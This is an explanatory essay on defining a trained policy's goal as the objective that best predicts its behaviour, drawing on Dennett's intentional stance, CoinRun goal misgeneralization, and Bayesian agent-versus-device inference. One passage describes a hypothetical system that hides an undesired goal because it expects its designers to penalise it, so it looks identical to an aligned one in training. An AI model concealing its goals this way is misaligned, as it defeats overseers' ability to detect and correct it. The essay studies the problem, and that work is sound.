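# Defining a trained policy's goal as the objective that best predicts its behaviour

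## The question of what a trained policy pursues

Under the predictive definition of a goal, a trained policy pursues whatever objective best predicts its behaviour. A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that maps what a system observes to what it does. The definition goes back to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who described in *Intentional Systems* (1971) how people predict a thing by treating it as a rational agent. Machine learning researchers later used the idea to describe networks that competently do something other than what their designers wanted.

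Most of the discussion concerns reinforcement learning. In the set-up described in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), the agent takes an action at every timestep and receives an observation and a number called the reward. The policy turns the history so far into a probability distribution over the next action. Training adjusts the network's weights so that actions leading to more reward become more likely. The paper uses the standard wording that the agent's objective is to maximise reward. That describes the problem the training algorithm has to solve, but the trained network may not have that objective, or any objective.

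### CoinRun

A simple video game shows why the goal a trained policy pursues can differ from the objective it was trained on. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun, a platform game built to measure how well agents cope with levels they have never seen. A program generates each level from a numerical seed. The character starts at the far left, and a single coin lies at the far right. The obstacles between them, some of which move, kill the character on contact. The only reward is a fixed positive amount for collecting the coin. The level ends when the character dies or collects the coin, or after 1,000 timesteps.

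Cobbe and colleagues built the game CoinRun to test whether agents were memorising their training levels. Agents trained on fewer than 4,000 levels overfitted substantially, and some overfitting was still noticeable at 16,000. But they drew the test levels from the same distribution as the training levels, so the coin was at the far right in both. A network could do equally well on this test by learning to find coins or by learning to get to the right-hand end.

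In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on 100,000 levels of CoinRun for 200 million timesteps. They used the later version of the game, from the Procgen benchmark suite described in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019). Agents received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and 0 for everything else. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. At test time, the researchers separated the coin from the end of the level by placing it at a random reachable location. The agents still got past the enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

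Moving the coin is a distribution shift, a change in the kinds of situations the policy meets after training. (A new level from the same generator is not a distribution shift, even if its layout is unfamiliar.) Langosco and colleagues call the outcome goal misgeneralization, in which the policy stays competent after the shift but appears to pursue an objective nobody intended.

### What the training reward leaves open

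So what was the agent pursuing during training, before anyone moved the coin?

The obvious answer is the coin, since only the coin paid. Nor was there any mistake in the reward: as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out in retelling the case, the agent received reward if and only if it collected the coin. But consider a second reward function, $R_{\text{end}}$, which pays 10 for arriving at the spot beside the end wall, coin or no coin. Call the original $R_{\text{coin}}$. On the training levels the coin is always at that spot, so for every trajectory $\tau$ (every sequence of situations and actions) that the agent could produce there,

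$$R_{\text{coin}}(\tau) = R_{\text{end}}(\tau).$$

The reward function affects training only through the numbers it returns, and here both functions return the same numbers. An engineer who swapped one for the other and kept the same random seed would end up with the same network, down to the last weight. If the training reward determined the goal, the network trained with one function would seek the coin, while an identical network trained with the other would seek the end of the level.

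Langosco and colleagues settle on "move right" as the proxy and suggest that it was easier for the agent to learn. A reward for every step to the right would come at different moments from the training reward, so the two would not match exactly, but it would favour much the same behaviour on the training levels.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes the general problem in terms of the network's parameters. Training selects a setting of the parameters by its score on the training data, but two settings $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ can both score well there and still behave differently on the test data. Which one training finds depends on the model's inductive biases (the kinds of solution it tends towards) and on accidents such as the random starting weights. The reward function does not determine the choice, because both settings satisfy it.

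*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes a system's purpose, which is what it is optimised to do, from its goal, which is what the system itself optimises for. What designers train a policy for is therefore its purpose, and not necessarily its goal. A bottle cap has the purpose of keeping water in a bottle, because a person searched for an object that would do so, but the cap doesn't optimise for anything. The paper also notes that once training ends, the learned algorithm's output no longer depends on the training objective. For example, the CoinRun network takes in pixels and puts out actions, and the reward is not among its inputs.

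Moving the coin counts against only one candidate objective, so it doesn't establish that the agent was after the right-hand end all along, as another reply claims. That reply may still turn out to be the best one. Langosco and colleagues point out that heading for a tall, left-facing wall would also explain the behaviour, and they favoured "move right" only after a further experiment with a wall the agent could pass through. Rules such as "press right, jump at gaps, avoid enemies" would predict the same moves without mentioning any objective, if they were detailed enough.

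The same problem arises in more capable systems, where more is at stake. In *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*, Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022) imagine one system that does what its designers intend and another that has an undesired goal but can work out that its designers would penalise it for showing this. The two behave identically in training by construction, so no one can tell them apart from the training record.

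### Three ways to predict a chess computer

All of this assumes that a claim about a policy's goal can be right or wrong. Dennett offered an account of what makes such claims right or wrong, though he was writing about beliefs and desires in general. His main example was a person playing against a chess computer and trying to predict its next move.

The player has three strategies, which Dennett calls stances:

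- From the *design stance*, the player uses knowledge of how the machine is designed, including its program, and follows the program's instructions to see what move comes out. The prediction holds as long as nothing breaks down.
- From the *physical stance*, the player starts from the actual physical state of the machine and applies the laws of nature, tracing the input energies through the circuits until type hits paper. Dennett thinks this would work in principle and would be a pointless labour in practice. It is, however, the only stance from which anyone can predict a malfunction.
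- From the *intentional stance*, the player sets aside program and circuits and asks what the most rational move would be, given the goals of chess, the rules, and the information the machine has. This assumes that the machine works as designed and also that the design is a good one.

Dennett held that the best chess programs of 1971 had become too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance, so an opponent's best hope was to predict their moves from the intentional stance. He acknowledged that such predictions fail if the program has a weakness the player doesn't know about, if several moves are equally good, or if the player is worse at chess than the program.

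Most importantly for the predictive definition, Dennett held that nothing is an intentional system in itself. It counts as one only relative to an observer who uses the intentional stance to make sense of its behaviour. An opponent takes the intentional stance towards the computer, an engineer redesigning it takes the design stance, and a repairer takes the physical stance. The choice is pragmatic, so one person can switch between stances without contradiction. Dennett's definition does not imply that the computer *really* has desires, only that ascribing desires to it works as a way of predicting it.

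CoinRun fits this scheme, with the complication that anyone who has a copy of the network can run it on the same screen and read off the exact probability of every action. In Dennett's terms that is a design-stance prediction, since it consists of following the program, and no statement of the agent's goal will be more accurate. But "it heads for the right-hand end" is short, and someone who knows it can forecast roughly what the agent will do on a new level without running the network. "Best predicts" must therefore take into account the effort of making a prediction as well as its accuracy.

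Dennett gives an example similar to the moved coin. Suppose an experimenter trains a mouse to take exactly four steps forward and press a bar with its nose for food, and then moves the bar an inch further away. If the mouse had learned only a pattern of bodily motion, it would jab its nose into empty air. Dennett expects it to take a fifth step, because it wants the food and believes that pressing the bar will bring it. The CoinRun agent doesn't follow the coin when it is moved, so assuming that it wants the coin leads to the wrong prediction. But it finds its way through levels it has never seen, so it isn't replaying a fixed sequence of button presses either. An observer can predict its behaviour rather well by ascribing to it the objective of reaching the end of the level.

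That ascription is not the only one available. Dennett observes that when an intentional prediction fails, people first revise what they take the system to know or want, and only later give up on its rationality. Either revision works for CoinRun. The agent may want to reach the end of the level, or it may want the coin and be wrong about where it is. Langosco and colleagues say that such an agent might not recognise a coin in an unfamiliar place. Dennett accepts that ascriptions of belief and desire depend on each other in this way, so an observer who wants to infer a single objective from behaviour has to assume something about what the agent knows.

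### The behavioural objective

In machine learning the corresponding term is "behavioural objective", which Hubinger and colleagues introduced in 2019. They define it informally as "the objective which appears to be optimized by the system's behavior". They then try to make this more precise by defining it as the objective that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover. Inverse reinforcement learning takes observed behaviour and infers a reward function that would account for it.

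The phrase about perfect inverse reinforcement learning is slightly older. Hubinger and colleagues credit it to Leike and colleagues, who had used it to define the "reward-result gap", the difference between the reward model a designer trains an agent on and the reward function the agent *seems* to be optimising. Langosco and colleagues later adopted the term "behavioural objective" and paired it with "intended objective", the reward the designers trained for. In CoinRun, the intended objective is getting the coin, and they take the behavioural objective to be moving right.

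Hubinger and colleagues needed the term "behavioural objective" mainly to contrast it with "mesa-objective". Their paper is about networks that are themselves optimisers, meaning that they search internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the network. The mesa-objective is the objective "actively being used" in that search. A system can have a behavioural objective without any internal search or represented objective, and they say that arguably everything has one, including bricks and bottle caps. A bottle cap's behavioural objective might assign 1 to whatever the cap does and 0 to anything else. The cap optimises this objective perfectly in every situation, but knowing that is not useful.

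The more formal version of the paper's definition is still not fully specified, because it relies on "perfect inverse reinforcement learning", which is not an algorithm that someone could run. A researcher would first have to decide whether the system ever makes mistakes, which actions were open to it, and what to do when two reward functions explain the behaviour equally well. The last problem already arises in one of the paper's own examples, in which an agent learns to navigate mazes where every door is red. One objective gives a reward of 1 for reaching a door and another gives a reward of 1 for reaching something red. The two are equivalent on these mazes, so no amount of observing the agent there can distinguish between them.

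Leike and colleagues describe recovering the reward function from the agent's *policy*. A policy specifies what the agent would do in every situation, including when it meets a blue door and a red object that isn't a door. That information may well break the tie. But the behavioural objective then depends on behaviour that nobody saw in training and that may never occur.

There are at least three ways to say what a policy's goal is. The predictive definition identifies it with the objective that best predicts what the policy does, so for CoinRun one would compare the forecasts that "get the coin" and "reach the end" yield. A second definition looks for an internal representation: Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, speak of internally-represented goals when a policy consistently selects its behaviour by predicting whether it will lead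 to some favoured outcomes. One could also use a test by retraining, on which a policy pursues an objective if further training on that objective, in new situations as well as old ones, would leave its behaviour much as it was. (Shah, Varma and colleagues use a related test, but for capability: a model is capable of a task if quick tuning is enough to make it do the task well.)

The predictive definition relies on behaviour alone, so it applies to networks whose workings nobody understands and to policies that carry out no internal search. But it is only as exact as the meanings given to "best" and "predicts", and Dennett's paper leaves both to the judgement of the person making the prediction.

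## A goal as the objective that best predicts behaviour

Two people who apply Dennett's idea to the same policy could easily disagree about which objective predicts it best. To settle the matter they need a way of scoring objectives against behaviour, and statistics has a standard one. Suppose an observer has a record of the situations $h_1, \dots, h_T$ that a policy met and the actions $a_1, \dots, a_T$ that it took in them. The policy's goal is then the objective $\hat R$ with the highest score:

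$$\hat R=\arg\max_{R\in\mathcal R}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(a_t\mid h_t,R)+\log w(R)\right].$$

The sum is the log-likelihood of the behaviour. For each step in the record, the observer calculates the action's probability if the policy were pursuing $R$, then adds up the logarithms. The sum is zero if every action is certain under $R$, and becomes more negative as the actions become less probable. The other term contains the prior weight $w(R)$, which is the observer's credence in $R$ before seeing any behaviour. By Bayes' rule, $\hat R$ is the most probable objective in the class given the record.

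### What the observer has to supply

The formula is only a template. The observer has to fill in five things:

- *The situations covered.* An objective predicts behaviour well or badly over some range of situations. The training levels of CoinRun, for instance, cannot separate "get the coin" from "reach the end".
- *The class of objectives*, $\mathcal R$. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, use functions that assign a utility between 0 and 1 to each history of observations and actions. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, also describes a tradition from theoretical neuroscience in which a goal is a probability distribution over the observations an agent would like to receive. A creature whose distribution puts nearly all its weight on a body temperature of 37°C will put on a coat in the cold.
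- *The behaviour model.* An objective does not by itself make any action probable. The observer also has to assume something about how a system with that objective would act.
- *The prior*, $w$. A common choice is a simplicity prior, which gives an objective less weight the longer its description.
- *A non-goal description.* The formula returns a winner for any system at all, including a falling stone. So the observer also needs a description with no objective in it, such as a direct rule from inputs to outputs, and should speak of a goal only if the best objective beats it.

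Orseau and colleagues use a simple behaviour model. Let $A$ be the set of available actions and $A^*_R(h)$ the ones that are best for objective $R$ in situation $h$. The system picks one of the best actions with probability $1-\epsilon$ and makes a mistake with probability $\epsilon$, so that

$$P(a\mid h,R)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{1-\epsilon}{|A^*_R(h)|} & \text{if } a\in A^*_R(h),\\[2ex] \dfrac{\epsilon}{|A|-|A^*_R(h)|} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

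If several actions are equally good, they share the probability equally. Other models are possible. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) considers systems that do the best they can with limited memory. The best policy for such a system sometimes involves acting at random.

Orseau and colleagues account for what the system knows by giving the agent a possibly imperfect model of its environment. McGregor and colleagues attribute beliefs and goals together, so each of their candidate descriptions combines a goal with an environment that the system supposedly believes it is in.

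Rohin Shah's *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* (2018) describes two tic-tac-toe programs that illustrate how much a policy's goal, defined this way, depends on the range of situations considered. One program reads the rules and uses the minimax algorithm, which searches possible continuations for the best move. The other looks up its move in a large table. They play the same moves in ordinary games, so the definition must give them the same goal there. Shah then reverses the rules, so that whoever gets three in a row loses. The minimax program still plays optimally, while the table keeps producing the old moves and loses to any half-competent opponent. The hypothesis "it is trying to win" now predicts the minimax program's moves but not the table's.

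Shah thinks that people who say an agent has a goal usually mean to predict what it will do in situations nobody has observed yet. If so, the definition should cover a wider range of situations, of which the record is only a sample. To tell the two programs apart, an observer has to see how each one plays the reversed game, or guess this from something other than its past moves.

There is no agreed way to fill in the template. In a September 2026 paper inviting mathematicians to work on AI safety, Levine calls the intentional stance an increasingly useful way to describe and predict AI agents, but he leaves precise definitions of "goal" and "belief" for mathematicians to supply.

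### Objectives that fit every policy

One objection would make the whole definition empty. For any behaviour whatever, there is some objective that fits it. Take a policy $\pi$ that always does the same thing in the same situation, and define

$$R_\pi(h,a)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } a=\pi(h),\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

This reward is given for doing exactly what $\pi$ does. A policy receives less reward wherever it departs from $\pi$, so $\pi$ is the only optimal policy. The bottle cap in the paper by Hubinger and colleagues had a reward of this kind. A constant reward is an even simpler trick, since every policy is optimal for it, including one that acts at random.

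McGregor and colleagues prove a version of this. In their framework, a system tries to maximise the probability that some success event happens at least once, and they look for every combination of goal and environment for which a given policy is optimal. They prove that every deterministic policy is the unique optimum for at least one such combination, and that no random policy is. Their construction is much like $R_\pi$. It uses an environment in which any deviation from the policy immediately and permanently reduces the probability of success to zero.

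McGregor and colleagues call the result, in a sense, a "no-go theorem". All deterministic behaviour is optimal for something, so optimality alone cannot distinguish agents from other systems. They cite the method of Orseau and colleagues as an attempt to detect agents from behaviour, and they think any such attempt has to overcome this difficulty. They also admit their framework cannot rank the permissible descriptions. They suspect that attributing to a real agent the belief that it must act exactly as it does would rarely help explain it, but they have no formal reason for preferring another explanation.

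The template ranks these objectives by how well each predicts the policy's behaviour and how much prior weight it has, so an objective doesn't score higher just because the policy is optimal for it.

Under the constant reward, every action is equally good, so the behaviour model gives each one the same probability. With four possible actions, that probability is 1/4, which is what an observer who knew nothing about the policy would guess.

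$R_\pi$ has the opposite problem. It predicts perfectly, but describing it takes as much space as describing the policy. To see why, suppose someone had a short description of $R_\pi$. They could recover the policy from it with a small fixed program that, in each situation, outputs the action the reward pays for. Write $\ell$ for the length in bits of the shortest description of something, and $c$ for the length of that small program. Then

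$$\ell(\pi)\le \ell(R_\pi)+c.$$

So the reward can be at most $c$ bits shorter than the policy. For a neural network, writing down $R_\pi$ amounts to writing down the network, and an objective that long has a tiny weight under a simplicity prior. The observer also gains nothing by describing the policy in terms of this goal, because the network itself makes the same perfect predictions and is about as long.

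### Compression

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) used the same trade-off between length and accuracy to test whether a pattern is real. He printed six pictures, each with ten rows of ninety dots. The same process generated all of them, ten black dots followed by ten white ones and so on, but with different amounts of random noise. Sending a picture exactly by giving the colour of every dot takes 900 bits. If there isn't much noise, it takes fewer bits to send "ten black, ten white, repeated, except for the following dots" with a list of the exceptions. The list grows with the noise. In the noisiest picture it is so long that the rule no longer saves any bits, and the pattern is no longer present in any useful sense. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot version, whether or not anyone can find it.

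The template applies this test to behaviour. If an observer assigns probability $p$ to an action, an efficient code needs about $-\log_2 p$ bits to report that the action occurred. With the prior $w(R)=2^{-\ell(R)}$ and logarithms to base 2, an objective's score is therefore minus the length of a message that reproduces the behaviour, so the best objective gives the shortest message. The message contains the objective, followed by corrections to its predictions.

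The figures in this example are invented. Suppose that an agent in a game like CoinRun has four actions and that the coin is no longer at the end of the level. The record contains 10,000 moves, and writing down the agent's network takes 20 million bits. In every situation, "get the coin" and "reach the end" each single out one best action. The agent takes the best action for getting the coin 60 per cent of the time and the best action for reaching the end 90 per cent of the time.

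| Objective | Bits to state it | Bits to correct its predictions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same reward whatever happens | 10 | 20,000 | 20,010 |
| Get the coin | 50 | 16,050 | 16,100 |
| Reach the end | 50 | 6,275 | 6,325 |
| Do exactly what this network does | 20,000,000 | 0 | 20,000,000 |

"Reach the end" wins easily, even though it gets one move in ten wrong.

The description "do exactly what this network does" is only six words long, but it predicts nothing unless the listener already has a copy of the network. Dennett discusses a similar trick in a footnote. Suppose the sender names each picture and transmits only the name, say "F". The message looks much shorter than 900 bits, but the receiver must already know which picture "F" refers to. A system that could name every possible picture of 900 dots would need names up to 900 bits long.

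This answer to the triviality argument has limits, because the corrections to "reach the end" get longer with every move while the length of the network stays the same. After about 32 million moves, the network would be the shorter description. Since it predicts the play just as well without any objective, the observer would then have no reason to speak of a goal. So "reach the end" is the better description for someone who wants a compact forecast of a limited stretch of play, but not for someone who wants to reproduce unlimited play exactly. Dennett holds that people often don't need every exception and accept a simple pattern they know to be noisy. How much noise to accept depends on the observer's purposes.

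Length also doesn't rule out every silly objective. Shah thinks that "human well-being" should count as a goal, while "the particular policy" and "pick actions that start with the letter A" should not, but he says he doesn't know how to draw the line in theory. Length rules out the particular policy if the policy is complicated. But "pick actions that start with the letter A" is very short, and it could predict some program perfectly. It can be rejected because "output an action that starts with A" is an equally short rule that makes the same predictions without mentioning a goal, so calling it a goal adds nothing.

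Orseau and colleagues discuss two examples that help show when a goal adds something. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating when it is too cold" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. The policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game go, can play at a high level by reacting to the board without any search. But a mechanical description of it would be a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, which is much longer than "it wants to win at go".

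The goal of winning at go predicts moves only for an observer who can already work out what good go moves are, and that planning has to be accounted for. It doesn't affect a comparison between two goals, because both use the same planning, but it does affect a comparison between a goal and a non-goal description. Orseau and colleagues note that if the non-goal descriptions include every possible program, one of them is a general planner, so a goal's advantage is at most the length of that planner. They warn that "everything may look like an agent" if the observer instead penalises non-goal descriptions for computing time but doesn't penalise agents for planning. To prevent this, they suggest giving objectives a lower prior weight.

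Counting bits also leaves out the calculation needed to make a prediction, and Dennett's Game of Life example depends on this. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that switch on and off according to one simple rule. It is possible to build a universal computer in it, and therefore one that plays chess against itself. An observer who applied the rule would predict every cell without error, but would have to follow a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand steps. An observer who recognised a chess player could work out the likely next move in their head, at some risk of being wrong. The rule takes only three or four sentences to state, so most of the saving is in calculation. A prior based only on length does not capture this saving, so an observer who cares about effort has to include it separately in the prior or the comparison.

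### Evidence, definition or convenience

Suppose the observer has made all these choices and "reach the end" predicts the agent's behaviour much better than the other candidate objectives. There are still three views about what this implies for the agent.

In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) argues that Dennett's criterion is a good test for intentional agency but a bad definition of it, because it makes agency seem to depend on the observer. If people can explain a system well by treating it as an agent, and especially if they cannot explain it well otherwise, he takes this as evidence that it really is one. He compares this with physicists' belief in gravity. They believe in gravity because assuming it explains so much, but gravity does not consist in the success of their explanations.

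The best argument for this view is that it lets a goal explain something. If the agent really is trying to reach the end of the level, that explains why the forecasts have succeeded so far and gives some reason to expect them to succeed on new levels. If having the goal were nothing more than the success of the forecasts, citing the goal to explain their success would be circular. The view also allows a well-supported attribution to be false. But it leaves open what the evidence is evidence *of*. According to Dennett, the philosopher Jerry Fodor answered this for beliefs by holding that they are real only if the pattern visible in behaviour also appears as structures in the brain. *Contextual emergence of intentionality* (2014) takes a related position, that predictability from the intentional stance is necessary but not sufficient for being a true believer.

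In his 1971 paper, Dennett required only that ascribing desires to a chess computer help predict its moves. He later made the stronger claim that any system people can reliably predict by taking the intentional stance towards it is a true believer, so having beliefs and desires consists in being predictable in this way. By 1991 he was calling his position a mild realism. He argued that the patterns the stance picks out are in the world, and that anyone who bets on them will make money, whereas people have got rich from astrology only by selling its patterns to others.

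Dennett requires nothing further inside the system mainly because behaviour can be orderly without the system containing a copy of that order. Selection gave birds wings that follow the principles of aerodynamics, though no bird contains a statement of those principles. Training is also a kind of selection, so it could produce a network that reliably heads for the end of the level without representing the end anywhere. Dennett answers the charge of circularity by arguing that finding such a predictive pattern is already finding a cause, because one can change things and test what difference it makes. For example, a "Free Lunch" sign draws a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo. The best way to predict this is from what people come to believe when they read it, since changing the sign's meaning makes more difference than changing the colour of its lettering. One can test a goal in the same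 way by moving the coin or the wall.

The remaining view is that talk of goals is merely convenient. Dennett attributes a similar view about beliefs to Richard Rorty, on which the pattern is only in the eyes of the beholders. List considers the objection that treating AI systems as agents may be a useful heuristic, but that they are really only mechanisms. He replies that the usefulness is itself evidence that they are agents, and that a correct algorithmic description doesn't make a higher-level one incorrect, just as neuroscience doesn't make it incorrect to say that people vote for reasons.

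McGregor and colleagues hold a more cautious version. They treat the intentional description as an optional perspective and ask only whether a system behaves *as if* it were an agent, so they can study thermostats without deciding whether a true agent would need something more. This view also suits their finding that many combinations of goal and belief fit the same behaviour, which they regard as a strength of the approach.

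Shah's essay offers probably the best reason to go further and deny that the goal belongs to the agent. People often treat a system as pursuing a goal because they have no better model of it, and they stop when they learn how it works. His example is OpenAI Five, which learned to play a video game by playing against itself. Someone who knows this can predict that it hasn't met certain tactics, such as standing still to become invisible, and will probably handle them badly. They couldn't have predicted this just from assuming that it is trying to win. If better knowledge makes the goal unnecessary, the goal may have been a fact about the observer's ignorance. But Shah also thinks that when goal-based predictions about an agent are very accurate in new situations, attributing a goal to it can be a claim about the agent itself.

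Suppose an observer watched the CoinRun agent before the coin was moved and said "it wants the coin". These views differ on whether the observer was right. If predictive success is only evidence of a goal, the observer had good evidence but may have been mistaken all along. On Dennett's later view, it depends on whether the goal is meant to cover levels where the coin is somewhere else. If goals are just a convenience, the observer made no mistake about the agent, but needs a different way to predict it once the coin has moved.

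## Inferring whether a system is an agent or a device

To decide whether a system has a goal, an observer has to compare descriptions of its behaviour that include an objective with descriptions that don't. Orseau and colleagues formalise this comparison by defining a *device* as a system the observer describes directly, by a rule from inputs to outputs, and an *agent* as one the observer describes by the function it optimises. Bayes' rule then gives a particular observer's probability that the system is an agent or a device, based only on its behaviour.

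"Agents and Devices" presents the device as a formal counterpart of Dennett's physical stance and leaves out the design stance. The label "physical" is a little misleading, because a rule from inputs to outputs contains no physics. For example, someone who predicts a CoinRun agent's behaviour by running its network is using a device description.

Three informal examples adapted from Dennett are a thermostat, which is a borderline case, AlphaGo's policy network, which is easier to describe by its goal, and a falling stone, which follows a parabola. Saying that the stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it takes that path and not another. Newtonian physics predicts the path directly, so the stone is a device.

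In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett offers a reason why attributing goals helps more with some systems than others. An animal seeks food in many different ways, in response to different sensory inputs. Bennett doubts that a physiological description would reveal anything common to all these behaviours but absent from behaviour unrelated to food. Describing them all as food-seeking unites them and allows predictions that would otherwise be impossible. A simple thermostat has only one switch to close, so a goal has much less to unite. Similarly, in the mathematics below, a goal does best when it covers many situations that a device description has to treat separately.

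### Two mixtures and Bayes' rule

The observer has a record of $T$ steps, with actions $a_{1:T}$, but doesn't know which device or which goal might lie behind them. Orseau and colleagues therefore take a weighted average over all the devices, and another over all the goals:

$$M_{\text{dev}}(a_{1:T})=\sum_{d}w(d)\,P(a_{1:T}\mid d),\qquad M_{\text{agt}}(a_{1:T})=\sum_{R}w(R)\,P(a_{1:T}\mid R).$$

These are the device mixture and the agent mixture. All the probabilities are conditional on what the system observed, which the notation leaves out. The weights are again prior weights and add up to 1 in each mixture.

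The observer then gives each mixture a prior probability of one half. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(\text{agent}\mid a_{1:T})=\frac{M_{\text{agt}}(a_{1:T})}{M_{\text{agt}}(a_{1:T})+M_{\text{dev}}(a_{1:T})}.$$

The factors of one half cancel. The same calculation gives each goal $R$ a probability proportional to $w(R)\,P(a_{1:T}\mid R)$, so the method can be used to infer which goal a system has as well as whether it has one.

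The template in the previous section picked out the single best objective, and here the observer averages instead. The difference is often small. Every term in the sum is at least zero, so for any goal $R$

$$-\ln M_{\text{agt}}(a_{1:T})\le -\ln P(a_{1:T}\mid R)-\ln w(R).$$

With four equally weighted goals, averaging over them lowers the log-probability of the behaviour by at most $\ln 4\approx 1.39$ compared with knowing the right goal, however long the record. Averaging also guards against overly flexible descriptions, because a family of devices that can fit any behaviour must spread its probability across all behaviours, leaving little for each.

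The rule assumes that every system is either an agent or a device. Langosco and colleagues, who later used the two mixtures to define goal misgeneralization, call this division somewhat restrictive and point out that a system made up of several agents doesn't fit it naturally. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) proposes dropping the comparison of predictions. (A POMDP is a decision problem in which the agent cannot observe the whole state of its environment.) The proposed test is whether a system's internal dynamics are consistent with holding beliefs about the hidden part of such a problem and acting optimally on them. This requires a model of the system's internal state, while Orseau and colleagues use only outward behaviour.

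In principle, the device mixture could include every computer program, weighted by length or by length and running time. For their experiments, Orseau and colleagues used much smaller classes, whose mixtures they could calculate exactly.

### The probability of a path under a goal

To say how probable a path is under a goal, the observer first has to know which actions were best for that goal. This is ordinary planning. The value of taking action $a$ in situation $h$ is the reward that follows immediately plus the discounted value of acting optimally afterwards:

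$$V_R(h,a)=\mathbb E\big[R(h')+\gamma\max_{a'}V_R(h',a')\big],$$

where $h'$ is the situation that results and $\gamma$ is a discount factor below 1. The best actions are those with the highest value. In the experiments, each goal is a place on a grid that gives a reward of 1. Discounting makes an early reward worth more than a late one, so the best actions are the steps along a shortest path.

The observer then applies the behaviour model from the previous section, with its error rate $\epsilon$. The model is a slight variant of the "epsilon-greedy" policy common in reinforcement learning. In the usual version, the system picks at random from *all* the actions with probability $\epsilon$, so it sometimes picks a best action by luck. Orseau and colleagues exclude the best actions from the random choice so that they can average over $\epsilon$ exactly.

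Suppose that $T^+$ of the $T$ actions were best for $R$ and the other $T^-$ were not. For a fixed error rate, the probability of the path is $K(1-\epsilon)^{T^+}\epsilon^{T^-}$, where

$$K=\prod_{\text{best steps}}\frac{1}{|A^*_k|}\;\prod_{\text{other steps}}\frac{1}{|A|-|A^*_k|}$$

accounts for choices among equally good or equally bad actions. Here $|A|$ is the number of actions and $|A^*_k|$ the number that were best at step $k$. The observer doesn't know the error rate, so Orseau and colleagues give every value between 0 and 1 equal weight and integrate:

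$$P(a_{1:T}\mid R)=K\int_0^1(1-\epsilon)^{T^+}\epsilon^{T^-}\,d\epsilon=\frac{K}{(T+1)\binom{T}{T^+}}.$$

Apart from the factor $K$, the formula depends only on the number of mistakes, not on when they happen. After $k$ steps, $k^+$ of them with a best action, the observer expects a best action next with probability $(k^++1)/(k+2)$. For a system that makes no mistakes, these probabilities are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, and their product over $T$ steps is $1/(T+1)$.

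Giving every error rate equal weight includes systems that are nearly always wrong, so the calculation can count perfect avoidance of a goal as evidence for an agent with that goal. If there are two actions and one is best at each step, always taking the worse one has probability $1/(T+1)$ under the goal, the same as always taking the better one. With four actions and one best, the problem mostly disappears, because the observer can't tell which of the three mistakes comes next.

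The model also treats all mistakes alike, whether an action is nearly optimal or disastrous. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) describes its approach as closely related, but derives its behaviour model from the principle of maximum entropy.

### The probability of a path under a device

The devices in the experiments react only to their last move and the kind of cell directly ahead in that direction. There are six kinds of cell (wall, empty, and balloons in four colours) and four possible last moves, which makes 24 contexts. A deterministic device assigns one of four actions to each context, so there are $4^{24}$ possible deterministic devices, or more than $10^{14}$. One example keeps moving in the same direction until there is a wall ahead, and then turns.

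Orseau and colleagues also allow for devices that don't always do the same thing in the same context. They give each context its own unknown probabilities for the four actions and average over all possible values, with equal weight. If the system was in context $c$ a total of $T_c$ times and took action $i$ on $T_{c,i}$ of them, the result is

$$M_{\text{dev}}(a_{1:T})=\prod_{c}\frac{(|A|-1)!\;\prod_i T_{c,i}!}{(T_c+|A|-1)!}.$$

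If the system has been in a context $n$ times and took action $i$ on $n_i$ of those occasions, the probability of $i$ on the next occasion is $(n_i+1)/(n+|A|)$. The first time, each of the four actions has probability 1/4. If the system then takes the same action each time, that action's probability rises to 2/5, then 3/6, then 4/7. In each new context, the probabilities start again at 1/4.

The agent descriptions plan routes using the exact row and column and the layout of the grid, while the device descriptions use only information about one cell ahead. Some of the apparent advantage of goals could therefore come from this extra information.

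### A worked example

Suppose a system takes ten steps straight to a goal. Four possible goals have equal weight, and only one fits the path. Each step has four possible actions, one of which is best. The device is in the same context throughout.

Under the goal that fits, all ten actions are best, so the path has probability $1/11$. That goal has a weight of 1/4, and the other three add so little that they can be ignored:

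$$M_{\text{agt}}\approx\frac14\cdot\frac1{11}=\frac1{44}.$$

For the device, one action occurs ten times in a single context:

$$M_{\text{dev}}=\frac{3!\;10!}{13!}=\frac{6}{11\cdot12\cdot13}=\frac1{286}.$$

The probability that the system is an agent is therefore

$$\frac{1/44}{1/44+1/286}=\frac{13}{15}\approx0.87.$$

The particular device family explains this result, which may seem surprising because moving ten steps in one direction is just what a very simple machine would do. An observer using the agent description has to learn only one error rate and incurs a factor-of-4 penalty for not knowing the goal. With the device description, the observer has to learn a separate probability for every action, starting from complete ignorance.

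A slightly different family of devices would remove the agent's advantage. Suppose each device has one preferred action, with all four equally likely beforehand, and departs from it with an unknown error rate, just as agents depart from their best actions. The probability of the path given a device is then also $\frac14\cdot\frac1{11}=\frac1{44}$, and the probability of an agent drops to one half. Langosco and colleagues later chose devices of roughly this kind. So the 0.87 depends as much on how the observer describes devices as on the path.

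The number of goals matters just as much. With 26 possible goals instead of four, the agent mixture gives the path a probability of $\frac1{26}\cdot\frac1{11}=\frac1{286}$, which is again a tie. With more than 26 goals, the inference would favour the device.

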